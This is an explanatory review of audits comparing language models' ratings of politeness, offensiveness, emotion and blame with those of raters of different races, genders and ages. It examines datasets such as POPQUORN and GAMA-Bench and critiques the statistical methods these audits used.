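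The comparison between high school and college graduates includes far more people. As described in the previous section, Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models were all closest to college graduates on average, but mostly closest to the less educated group on offensiveness. When the groups had equal numbers of raters, the average result reversed for only two models. Similarly, GPT-4o and Claude were about 0.1 points closer to college graduates than to high school graduates on politeness, but not on offensiveness.

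Age may matter more than race for offensiveness ratings. The gap between the models' ratings and a person's grew by about 0.01 points for each year of the person's age, so GPT-4o and Claude would be about 0.4 points further from a 65-year-old's ratings than from a 25-year-old's. The published coefficient is rounded, so this difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Most of Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models were also closest to the youngest raters, whereas the base models were generally closest to the oldest. Instruction tuning may therefore change whose ratings a model matches.

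### Do larger models have smaller gaps?

Larger models predict people's ratings better overall. Among Occhipinti and colleagues' 12 instruction-tuned models, the logarithm of the number of parameters correlated at 0.85 with the similarity score averaged over all groups. Instruction tuning also helped, with tuned models scoring 0.077 higher than base models, equivalent to 0.31 scale points.

Better overall accuracy doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If switching to a larger model reduces the average error from 1.0 to 0.8 points for White raters and from 1.2 to 1.0 for Black raters, the larger model is more accurate for both groups, but the gap is still 0.2 points.

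Racial gaps did not change consistently between smaller and larger models. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.27 points with GPT-3.5 to 0.11 with GPT-4 on politeness, and from 0.32 to 0.22 on offensiveness. From Tulu2-7B to Tulu2-13B, the gap grew slightly on politeness, and on offensiveness it changed from a small lean toward Black raters to a small lean toward White raters. In both families the larger model was also closer to women on politeness, which led Sun and colleagues to warn that scaling up may not reduce bias. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, especially as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than size.

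### The same raters in all three audits

The three audits share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent audits would be. Two rely entirely on POPQUORN, which also supplies 84 percent of the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used. Black raters' share of the labels suggests that only about 30 of them rated the comments and about 60 rated the emails. If these raters happened to be unusual, every model in every audit could show the same misleading gap. For the same reason, the results for the 12 instruction-tuned models, which were all closer to White raters, are not 12 independent confirmations.

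The tweets rated for intimacy are the only data independent of POPQUORN. A separate group of 237 people gave them 11,355 ratings, and all 12 instruction-tuned models again gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black raters. The gap is therefore less likely to come from a few unusual raters in POPQUORN.

Black raters, who gave higher scores than White raters for both politeness and offensiveness, also rated tweets as about 0.17 points more intimate. Higher scores on three such different questions suggest that some of the difference comes from how people use a five-point scale rather than from what they think of the texts. If so, part of the difference between a model's scores and Black raters' scores may also reflect how the model uses the scale.

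### Models released in 2026

None of the three audits covers the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest models tested on POPQUORN appear in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, which includes GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. It breaks down errors by group only for GPT-5.2, and only by age. GPT-5.2's estimate of how often raters find comments offensive was off by 28 percentage points for those aged 50 and over, and by 14 points for those under 35.

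The study used 1,000 ratings per task. Its sampling figures suggest that only about 45 of the offensiveness ratings came from Black raters. The researchers did not look for a gap of 0.2 points, and 45 ratings would have been too few to detect one reliably.

Its other results show why the findings for older models may not apply to newer ones. People rated comments as offensive 32 percent of the time. The average error across groups was 8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 for GPT-5.2, 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67 for Mistral Large 3. An error of 67 points means that Mistral Large 3 rated nearly every comment as offensive. Such a model could easily match Black raters more closely than White raters simply because Black raters gave higher scores. The wording of the prompt also changed the results considerably. Adding ten example ratings to the prompt reduced Claude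 Sonnet 4.6's error from 38 points to 6.

Other recent work doesn't fill the gap. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, used POPQUORN to test five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For prompts without demographic information, they measured agreement with all raters pooled together, so their results don't show which groups the models matched best. Omar and colleagues did test GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately for each racial group, but on the safety of chatbot conversations.

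No published study appears to compare Black and White raters' politeness or offensiveness ratings with those of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3, or newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Such a study would be cheap. The POPQUORN dataset of about 5,200 emails and comments is public, and the entire study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its many demographic prompts, cost $114 in usage fees.

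## Why studies of the same question disagree

The POPQUORN audits mostly found models closer to White raters, but studies of other data have reached different conclusions. Santy and colleagues found that GPT-4's hate-speech labels were closer to Asian American raters' than to White raters'. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found no group whose ratings of chatbot conversations' safety GPT-4 matched significantly better or worse than the rest. Brown and colleagues concluded that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern". Small samples explain some of this disagreement, and differences in texts, raters and metrics explain much of the rest.

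### Hate speech and chatbot safety

The evidence that GPT-4 agrees most with Asian American raters is weak. Santy and colleagues found that its answers on 300 statements correlated at 0.39 with Asian American raters' averages, 0.38 with White raters', 0.37 with Black raters' and 0.31 with Latino raters'. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the 0.01 gap between Asian American and White raters is too small to be meaningful. When GPT-4 judged how acceptable various actions are, its answers correlated most with White raters' (0.70), followed by Asian American (0.63), Black (0.57) and Latino raters' (0.54).

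Other systems gave different results on the same 300 hate-speech statements. Rewire, a commercial hate-speech detector, correlated at 0.56 with White raters and 0.36 with Black raters. Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, correlated less with White raters (0.29) than with any other ethnic group. These figures also depend on the number of raters, because noise lowers the correlations most for the smallest groups. On average, each statement had about six labels from White raters, two from Asian American raters and fewer than one from Black raters. GPT-4 could therefore agree more closely with Black raters than with White ones, even though its correlations with the two groups are nearly equal.

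Movva and colleagues dealt with noise more carefully. They used DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations rated by 112 people in ten combinations of race and gender. GPT-4 scored each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe), and the researchers correlated its scores with the share of each group that found the conversation unsafe. They then ran a permutation test, shuffling the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times. All ten original correlations fell within the range containing 99 percent of the shuffled results.

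But that range was wide. For Latina women it ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so a real difference of 0.05 would probably have gone unnoticed. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is too small to settle the question. Their result is compatible with either a modest lean toward White raters or no lean at all.

They also found that individual raters differed widely in how closely their ratings correlated with GPT-4's, with a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters. Within single groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, so people who shared a race and gender often varied at least as much as the whole pool.

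GPT-4's agreement with the raters also varied with the topic of the conversation. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters found unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated another 21 unsafe that most raters found safe, and 15 of those mostly involved a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. If groups differ in how they feel about advice or stereotypes, the mix of topics in a dataset could determine which group's ratings a model appears to match.

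*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) offers further evidence that the choice of data matters. It compared models with groups of raters defined by gender, age and world region. When a model's labelling profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the closest groups varied from model to model. When the profiles came from three other datasets, the closest group was always women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, and the furthest was men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

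### The same models on five datasets

Alipour and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by running the same models on five datasets of offensive or hateful language, with about 219,000 human labels in total. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller open model, Solar-10.7B-Instruct, on all five, and got similar results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of them. The models answered the same questions as the human raters, with no mention of anyone's race or gender.

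Annotators with Attitudes contains 626 posts, many about Black people, labelled by 177 raters. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains 44,232 posts labelled by 280 raters. The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with each group's average ratings.

| Dataset | Labels | Men | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
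| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| NLPositionality | 4,417 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| POPQUORN | 12,088 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 | – |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Only the gap between Black and White raters had the same direction in all five datasets, and none of its ten confidence intervals for GPT-4o mini and Gemini included zero. The direction of the other gaps varied by dataset. For example, GPT-4o mini was slightly closer to Hispanic raters than to White raters in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but closer to White raters in the other two datasets that included both groups.

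The result was less clear when Alipour and colleagues used each group's majority label instead of its average. Gemini then correlated slightly better with Black raters (0.85) than with White raters (0.84) in Annotators with Attitudes, and the confidence interval for Gemini's gap in NLPositionality included zero.

Noise would also shift the gap in this direction. White raters supplied at least about twice as many labels as Black raters in every dataset, so the White raters' averages are more reliable. Steiger's Z test and the bootstrap do not correct for this difference in reliability.

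POPQUORN shows how large the effect can be. If its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 is roughly the reliability of one rating, the average of n ratings has a reliability of

0.29n / (1 + 0.29(n − 1))

and noise multiplies a model's correlation by the square root of this. Each comment had about 6.4 White raters. The comments that Black raters scored had about 1.6 of them, and those that Asian raters scored had about 1.3. If GPT-4o mini predicted all three groups equally well, its correlation of 0.67 with White raters would correspond to about 0.49 with Black raters and 0.47 with Asian raters. The measured correlations were 0.42 and 0.48. By this rough estimate, noise explains all of the gap for Asian raters and about 70 percent of the gap for Black raters. Gemini's figures follow the same pattern.

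### Text difficulty, strictness and agreement within a group

Alipour and colleagues looked for other explanations with the logistic regression described earlier, which avoids noisy averages by predicting exact agreement with individual labels. The regression has one observation per human label, so it apparently covers only one model's answers.

| Predictor | Demographics and dataset | With added variables |
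|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | −0.071 | −0.118 |
| Asian rather than White | −0.175 | −0.127 |
| Hispanic rather than White | 0.049 | −0.045 (n.s.) |
| Woman rather than man | −0.021 | −0.036 |
| Text difficulty | | −1.747 |
| Rater's strictness | | 0.499 |
| Agreement with own ethnic group | | 0.251 |
| Agreement with own gender | | 0.208 |
| Offensiveness label | | 1.788 |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.015 | 0.213 |

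Pseudo-R² measures how well a regression predicts the outcome, from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly). A negative coefficient means less agreement. If a model matches 60 percent of White raters' labels, a coefficient of −0.071 implies that it matches about 58 percent of Black raters' labels.

**Text difficulty** measures how evenly the raters' labels for a text are spread over the options. It could create an apparent racial gap if one group received harder texts. Suppose a model agrees with 80 percent of labels on easy texts and 40 percent on hard ones, whatever the rater's race. If 30 percent of the texts given to White raters are hard, and 50 percent of those given to Black raters, the model will agree with 68 percent of White raters' labels and 60 percent of Black raters'. Difficulty had a very large effect. Where agreement is 60 percent on a text of average difficulty, it would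 be about 78 percent on a text one standard deviation easier and 39 percent on a text one standard deviation harder.

Part of this effect arises because most texts in the two largest datasets have only two or three labels, and if two raters disagree, the model can match at most one of them. A text may also count as difficult because Black and White raters judge it differently, in which case adjusting for difficulty removes some of the disagreement that the researchers want to study.

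**Strictness**, which Alipour and colleagues call sensitivity, is a rater's rank among the people who labelled the same text. Developers train models to discourage offensive content, so models may agree more often with strict raters. A few strict or lenient raters can then make it look as if models agree more or less with a whole demographic group. About 4 percent of the Social Bias Inference Corpus's raters are Black, which implies roughly a dozen people, each of whom labelled nearly 400 posts on average.

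**Agreement within a group** is how close a rater's label is to the average for their own ethnic group or gender. Differences in this agreement could create an apparent gap between groups, because exact agreement favours groups whose members agree with each other. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* acknowledges the same problem with its error measure, which cannot separate a model's correctable errors from disagreement within the group.

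One weakness of the agreement measure is that the group's average, under the published definition, seems to include the rater's own label. If only one Black person rated a text, that person's label equals the average and counts as perfect agreement. The regression would then predict that the model matches Black raters unusually often, and when the model didn't, the Black coefficient would become more negative.

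That coefficient did become more negative, from −0.071 to −0.118, when Alipour and colleagues added these variables. Strictness is another possible reason. If Black raters are stricter on average, as they were in POPQUORN, and the model agrees more with strict people, their strictness hides part of the gap until the regression adjusts for it. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, these variables don't account for the gap.

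### What the rise in pseudo-R² means

Alipour and colleagues conclude that these other factors explain more of the variation in agreement than demographics do. The numbers support this, but the comparison between 0.015 and 0.213 is harder to interpret than it looks.

The figure of 0.015 reflects the dataset as well as demographics, because the regression includes both. The odds of agreement were almost three times as high in NLPositionality as in Annotators with Attitudes, so much of the 0.015 may come from differences between datasets.

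The figure of 0.213 includes the offensiveness label, which the published table describes as the rater's own. Knowing this label helps predict whether the model agrees with the rater, even if the model's answers don't depend on the text. A model that calls 80 percent of posts offensive at random will match 80 percent of the "offensive" labels and 20 percent of the "harmless" ones. Part of the improvement therefore reflects which answers the model gives most often.

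*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined tweets that people had rated for sexism. Raters' demographics accounted for only about 8 percent of the variance in the human labels, and the content of the tweets mattered much more. A figure this low would be expected even if groups held different views, because one group's average view can differ consistently from another's while individual labels vary for many other reasons.

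### Closer to women or to men?

The correlations and the regression give different results for gender. All three models' labels correlated more strongly with women's labels than with men's in four of the five datasets. In the regression, which used exact agreement, the model matched women's labels about half a percentage point less often than men's.

One possible reason is that correlation ignores a constant offset between a model's ratings and people's, while exact agreement doesn't. A model can therefore rank comments much as women do but still give the same ratings as men more often.

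The sizes of the datasets may matter more. The count of four to one gives each dataset equal weight, but the regression gives each label equal weight, and half the labels come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the only dataset where correlation favours men. Suppose a model matches women's labels 1 point more often than men's in the other four datasets and 2 points less often in that one. The pooled difference is

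0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points

The results favour women in four datasets but disfavour them when the data are pooled, even though the metric is the same. A separate regression for each dataset would show whether pooling caused the reversal.

Neither result is strong evidence of a general gender bias. For GPT-4o mini and Gemini, the difference in correlation was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two datasets. The correlation was higher for women in Measuring Hate Speech and higher for men in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, both by about 0.02 to 0.03.

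### The case that the gaps are too small to matter

Brown and colleagues reached the most reassuring conclusion. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings, on NLPositionality and on toxicity labels for 2,095 Wikipedia comments. They ran each model on three versions of the prompt, which gave nine answers per text. As in the regression above, the outcome was whether the model's label exactly matched a rater's.

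The direction of the gaps varied by dataset. The models agreed more with White raters on both POPQUORN tasks, but more with non-White raters on NLPositionality. They agreed more with men on Wikipedia comments, but on the other tasks they mostly agreed more with women and non-binary people, whom the study combined. Within a dataset, the gaps usually ran in the same direction for all three models, so Brown and colleagues attributed the differences to the raters and texts rather than to the models.

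They put the probability of agreeing with one group rather than another between 0.46 and 0.55. These figures appear to be regression coefficients converted so that 0.50 means no difference. If so, 0.55 means that the odds of agreement are 1.22 times as high for the first group as for the second, so a model that matches 60 percent of the second group's labels would match about 65 percent of the first group's.

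Merging everyone who isn't White into one category seriously weakens the racial comparison. In POPQUORN, Black raters found the same comments more offensive than White raters did, while Hispanic raters found them less offensive. If a model agreed with 50 percent of Black raters' labels, 70 percent of Hispanic raters' and 60 percent of White raters', merging equal numbers of Black and Hispanic labels would give 60 percent and hide both gaps. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also warn that groups within a single attribute, such as race, can react to the same words in opposite ways.

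Another problem with the NLPositionality result is that Brown and colleagues seem to have counted most people with no recorded ethnicity as non-White, including many who live outside the United States. About 30 percent of Santy and colleagues' labels come from people who described themselves as White, 20 percent from people who gave another ethnicity, and half from people with no recorded ethnicity. Yet Brown and colleagues list 296 White raters, 766 non-White raters and only 19 with missing data. The models also judged whether comments were toxic, while the human raters had judged whether they were hate speech. The reversal in the racial results depends entirely on this doubtful comparison, because the Wikipedia data doesn't record race.

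Whether a gap of five percentage points is small depends on the use. We can infer little about any one person from it. The choice of model and the raters' disagreement about a text both predicted agreement better than demographics did, so a developer might improve the labels more by changing the model than by trying to close a demographic gap.

Over a million yes-or-no moderation decisions, though, a reader whose group the model matches 65 percent of the time would disagree with 350,000, and a reader whose group it matches 60 percent of the time would disagree with 400,000. Collecting more data doesn't remove this difference. In a study of 100,000 comments, chance alone would put an estimate of the share that people find offensive off by about 0.3 percentage points at most, but the extra disagreements could bias that estimate by 5 points for one group if they all ran in the same direction.

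The findings support the conclusion that average gaps between broad groups were modest for three models on these tasks, which is narrower than the conclusion in the abstract. Brown and colleagues come close to saying this in their limitations section, where they write that they are "not able to provide clear evidence regarding bias".

### Irony, sarcasm and Brexit tweets

A more recent check also gave mixed results. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,000 labels from each of three further datasets. The model had to detect irony in online replies, sarcasm in responses to everyday situations, and hate speech in tweets about Brexit. Half of the people who rated the tweets were Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom.

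The study describes the error rates as relatively flat across groups. They were between 15 and 23 percent on the Brexit tweets for every group and prompt, and between 25 and 39 percent on irony. The 38 percent error rate for Black raters mentioned earlier, well above the other ethnic groups' rates, comes from the sarcasm data.

The contrast between these datasets is less clear than it seems. Error rates on irony span nearly as wide a range as those on sarcasm (23 to 39 percent). The study's sampling figures imply that about 115 of the sarcasm labels came from Black raters, so their error rate has a margin of error of about 9 points. The gap could therefore be due to chance, as the correction for multiple testing also indicated.

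### Is strictness a nuisance or part of a group's view?

Even with perfect data, researchers could disagree about how large a racial gap is because they disagree about what to control for. Strictness is the hardest case. Suppose a model agrees with 50 percent of strict raters' labels and 80 percent of lenient raters' labels, whatever their race. If 60 percent of Black raters and 30 percent of White raters are strict, the model agrees with

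0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 percent of Black raters' labels

0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 80 = 71 percent of White raters' labels

The gap is 9 points. After adjusting for strictness, it is zero. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions.

A handful of people may supply most of a small group's labels, and their habits are weak evidence about the group. Some people also choose higher numbers on any scale. Adjusting for these individual differences helps to show whether the model misjudges particular texts in a way that depends on race, or is generally more lenient than the people who happened to take part.

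The case against adjusting for strictness is that strictness may result from belonging to the group. A Black rater may recognise a coded insult that others miss, or take a slur more seriously after hearing it used as a threat. Rating more comments as offensive for these reasons is a judgement about the comments. Comparing Black raters only with equally strict White raters then removes the difference that made the model less accurate for them. A Black forum user would still disagree with the moderation more often, regardless of the adjusted coefficient.

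To estimate how well a model serves a group, researchers should report the unadjusted gap, with a margin of error that accounts for how few people it may be based on. To find out why the gap exists, they can adjust for strictness and see how the gap changes.

Researchers can also test why one group of raters scores comments more strictly than another. If the group gives higher scores even to plainly harmless comments, its members probably use the scale differently. If it gives higher scores only to comments that insult people like them, the difference is more likely to reflect a real judgement. The reference comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which were each labelled by many raters, would suit a first test because raters from every group scored them.

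## When the gender or race of the person judged changes the answer

The audits discussed so far examined the raters' gender and race. Results for the gender and race of the person judged vary a good deal. In one study, GPT-4o interpreted White faces more accurately than non-White ones. Ten models blamed men more than women for the same misconduct. But when researchers swapped the gender in 1,000 captions, six models chose each emotion about as often as before.

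### Comparing groups and comparing pairs

One way to test for this bias is to compare a model's accuracy across groups, for example on photographs of White and non-White people. The equalized odds metric similarly compares error rates across groups.

Each gender or racial group is represented by different photographs, so a gap in a model's accuracy between groups may come from the photographs rather than from the model. People's accuracy also varies with the gender of the face. In *Validation of the P1vital® Faces Set*, participants recognised anger, happiness and surprise more accurately on men's faces, and fear, sadness and neutral expressions more accurately on women's. With another set of photographs, they recognised 58 percent of men's expressions and 52 percent of women's. A model could show the same 6-point gap only because that set's photographs of women are harder to read, so researchers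 need human scores on the same photographs for comparison.

The other design uses counterfactual pairs and changes only the cue to gender or race. Let f(i, woman) and f(i, man) be the model's ratings of the two versions of item i, and N the number of pairs. Then

average signed shift = (1/N) × Σ [f(i, woman) − f(i, man)]

flip rate = (number of pairs with different answers) / N

Suppose a model rates the politeness of 100 emails, each signed once by Sheila and once by Steven. It gives Sheila one point more on 10 emails, one point less on another 10, and the same rating on the other 80. The average signed shift is zero, but the flip rate is 20 percent. The model may favour women in some situations and men in others, or its answers may be unstable. Running the identical prompt twice would help distinguish these explanations, because the name can't cause any flips between those two runs.

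The paired test compares a model's two answers with each other, not with a correct label, so a model that calls everybody angry passes. If the answers differ, the data don't show which one is right. The cue used to signal gender or race may also change more than intended, since a first name can also suggest age or social class.

### Why pairs need a paired test

Suppose a model reads 1,000 captions in two versions, one about a man and one about a woman, and decides whether the person in each version is angry.

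| | Woman: angry | Woman: not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Man: angry | 95 | 5 |
| Man: not angry | 25 | 875 |

The model calls 120 women and 100 men angry. An ordinary chi-square test treats the 2,000 captions as unrelated and gives a value of 2.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The test therefore counts differences between scenes as noise, although both versions of each caption describe the same scene.

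McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the answer changed. If gender made no difference, about as many flips should go one way as the other. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 5)² / 30 = 13.3

This is far above 3.84. The same answers that looked like chance variation in the unpaired test are strong evidence of a shift when the test uses the pairing. For ratings on a scale, a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the pairing.

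### Labels that carry the raters' own bias

An accuracy comparison can also miss a bias the model shares with the people who labelled the data. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1976 experiment in which people watched an infant's emotional reaction. They tended to call it anger if they believed the infant was a boy, and fear if they believed it was a girl.

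Suppose raters call 30 of 100 men's frowns angry, but only 20 of 100 identical frowns on women. A model that copies the raters' labels is 100 percent accurate for both groups. A model that calls the same 25 frowns angry in each group makes at least five errors per group, so its accuracy is lower because it treats women and men alike.

The best-known case involves dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that in several widely used datasets, tweets with features of African American English were labelled toxic more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as offensive. When told which dialect a tweet was probably written in, raters were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading the dialect.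 An accuracy test based on those labels would count many of the classifiers' false alarms as correct.

### Reading emotions from the eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test consists of 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around people's eyes, and everyone pictured is White. For each photograph, the test taker chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024) introduced a replacement with 37 colour photographs of people of several races in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*. According to Wellesley College's *An accurate and inclusive test of mindreading*, they made it with a diverse group of Boston actors after participants of colour in mental health studies had called the original offensive.

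Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave the multiracial test to GPT-4o 400 times, 200 with upright photographs and 200 with inverted ones. They also tested 400 people. GPT-4o did better than people on upright faces and worse on inverted ones. It was significantly more accurate on White faces than on non-White faces, while people showed no significant difference.

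The human result makes it less likely that the non-White photographs were simply harder. GPT-4o is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data ended in October 2023, six months before the test came out.

However, the test has only 37 faces, and showing them to a model 200 times doesn't add more faces. GPT-4o tends to repeat its mistakes from one run to the next. Suppose 18 of the faces are White and 19 are not, and GPT-4o always misreads two of the White faces and four of the others. Its error rates are then 11 and 21 percent. Over 200 runs it gives 7,400 answers, and a significance test that treats them as independent would put the gap more than 11 standard errors from zero. If each face is counted once, the gap is 0.8 standard errors, which is well within chance.

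Strachan and colleagues' regression adjusts for each run but not for each face, so it is open to this problem. It supports the conclusion that GPT-4o did worse on the non-White faces tested, but is much weaker evidence about non-White faces in general. Their comparison by race also seems to combine upright and upside-down photographs, although few applications would involve upside-down faces. The racial difference no longer appears in the abstract of the journal version, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026).

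Comparing results on the original test and the multiracial one may not measure a racial gap. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) ran GPT-4o 100 times on each test and compared its results with existing ones from 17,680 people on the original and 9,295 on the multiracial version.

| | Original test | Multiracial test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 83% |
| People | 71% | 62% |

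GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on the multiracial test than on the original, and people scored 9 points lower. The multiracial test is harder for both, so GPT-4o's drop doesn't show whether it is racially biased. GPT-4o may also have seen the original photographs in training, as they are decades old and thousands of papers cite the test.

Another study found that GPT-4o's accuracy was consistent across White, Black and Korean versions of the eyes test, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. This doesn't necessarily contradict Strachan and colleagues, who compared faces within one test. The other study compared separate tests with different photographs, so if the Black version happened to be easier, equal scores could hide a racial gap in accuracy.

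The evidence on sex is no stronger. GPT-4o and people both did better on women's faces in the multiracial test. Turning the photographs upside down lowered GPT-4o's accuracy most on men's faces, to below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The original test, which *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* used to evaluate ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, has 18 photographs of men and 18 of women. One photograph changes the accuracy for either sex by 5.6 percentage points, so the test could miss a sizeable difference.

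Larger collections of photographs would measure differences between the sexes more precisely. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o recognised 86 percent of the expressions in NimStim, a set of 672 photographs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74 percent. If half of those photographs showed women, the difference between GPT-4o's accuracy on women and on men would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The true margin would be wider, because each actor appears in many photographs.

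The source of the photographs matters as much as their number, as a test of older software shows. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* tested two programs on photographs whose expressions all human raters had agreed on. FaceReader correctly identified the expressions on 85 percent of the East Asian faces and 100 percent of the Caucasian faces, while DeepFace did so on 71 and 87 percent. Differences in lighting, cameras and acting styles may have contributed to these large gaps, because the two groups of photographs came from different datasets.

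### A thousand captions with the gender swapped

Herbert and colleagues worked with text to avoid differences between photographs. They took 1,000 computer-generated captions that describe a person in a photograph and swapped the person's gender, changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". Six models then chose, from a list of 26 emotions, the ones the person was most likely to feel.

For each model and emotion, a chi-square test compared how often the model chose that emotion for women and for men. DeepSeek's model never chose "sensitivity", which leaves 155 tests. About eight should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, but only four do: doubt or confusion for GPT-4o mini, pleasure for Mistral, and anticipation and sensitivity for Llama. The smallest p-value is about 0.004, so none would remain significant after a correction for 155 tests, which would require a p-value below 0.0003.

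Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a significant gender bias for at least one emotion, but only three of the six do. This criterion is also very easy to meet by chance. If 26 tests are independent, an unbiased model has a 74 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, so four or five of six unbiased models would be expected to meet it.

But the results don't show that the models are free of gender bias either, because the test was unpaired. It appears to compare each emotion's share of all the labels a model gave to women with its share for men, as if the labels came from unrelated captions. This makes the test too conservative, which may be why fewer than eight results fell below 0.05. The test would still have detected a large difference in totals, so the study is reasonable evidence against large overall shifts, but it could have missed a small, consistent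 one.

The test also can't detect flips that cancel out. If a model reported anger in 50 captions only when they described a man, and in 50 others only when they described a woman, the totals would be equal. The statistic would then be zero, despite a flip rate of 10 percent. The chi-square statistic also has no sign, so even the four low p-values don't show which gender got the emotion more often. The models answered both versions of every caption, so McNemar's test could use the paired answers directly.

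Five of the six models chose more emotion labels in total for women than for men, though by at most 3 percent. The sixth, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), chose slightly more for men.

Herbert and colleagues also tried to reduce bias in Mistral. After they trained it on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with the same emotions, it had no p-values below 0.05. The original model had only one out of 26, so there was little detected bias to remove, though they regard the training as a success. Adding a matched pair of examples to the prompt increased the number of emotions with p-values below 0.05 to five.

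Their experiment with Mistral shows that labels can carry gender differences into a model. They trained one copy on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, using the emotions that human raters had chosen for each photograph as labels. Both copies then labelled the same 1,000 captions, from which the researchers had removed all mention of gender. The copy trained on captions about women more often chose "suffering" (79 times against 20) and "surprise" (102 against 36), while the other more often chose "fear" (59 against 23) and "disquietment" (188 against 76).

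Raters may have interpreted women's and men's expressions differently, or the photographs may have shown women and men in different situations. With only 200 captions for each gender, chance could also have made the two sets differ. Whatever the cause, the labels changed how each copy judged people whose gender was not given.

### Blame for the same misconduct

The clearest effects of gender appear in advice about bad behaviour, where models disfavour men. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user confesses to something unreasonable and asks for an opinion. In one, the user keeps bees with a partner and has diverted the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. The prompt begins either with "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, or with "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

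Ten models replied to both versions. Gemini 3 Pro then scored each reply on six measures, including how severe it made the behaviour sound (1 to 5) and how fully it blamed the user (0 to 100). The table gives the blame scores of five models for conflicts between partners.

| Model | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 22.3 |
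| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 37.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7 | 36.7 | 19.0 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 7.5 |

All ten models blamed men more than women, by an average of 23 points. Replies to men contained 3.3 more punitive words and had severity scores 0.40 points higher. Replies to women contained 1.3 more sympathetic or explanatory words, and a larger share of their text expressed empathy.

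These prompts change the partner's gender along with the user's, so the gap could come from harshness toward men, protectiveness toward women who have been wronged, or both. Adding same-sex couples would help separate these explanations. If a man who wrongs his boyfriend got as much blame as a man who wrongs his girlfriend, the user's gender would be the more likely cause.

A second set of scenarios, about conflicts at work and in public, comes closer to isolating the effect of the user's gender because it never mentions the other person's gender. The models still blamed men more, but only by about 6 points, so part of the 23-point gap may depend on the partner's gender. But the situations also differ, and Si and colleagues suggest that public disputes give a model fewer opportunities to discuss insecurity or repairing a relationship.

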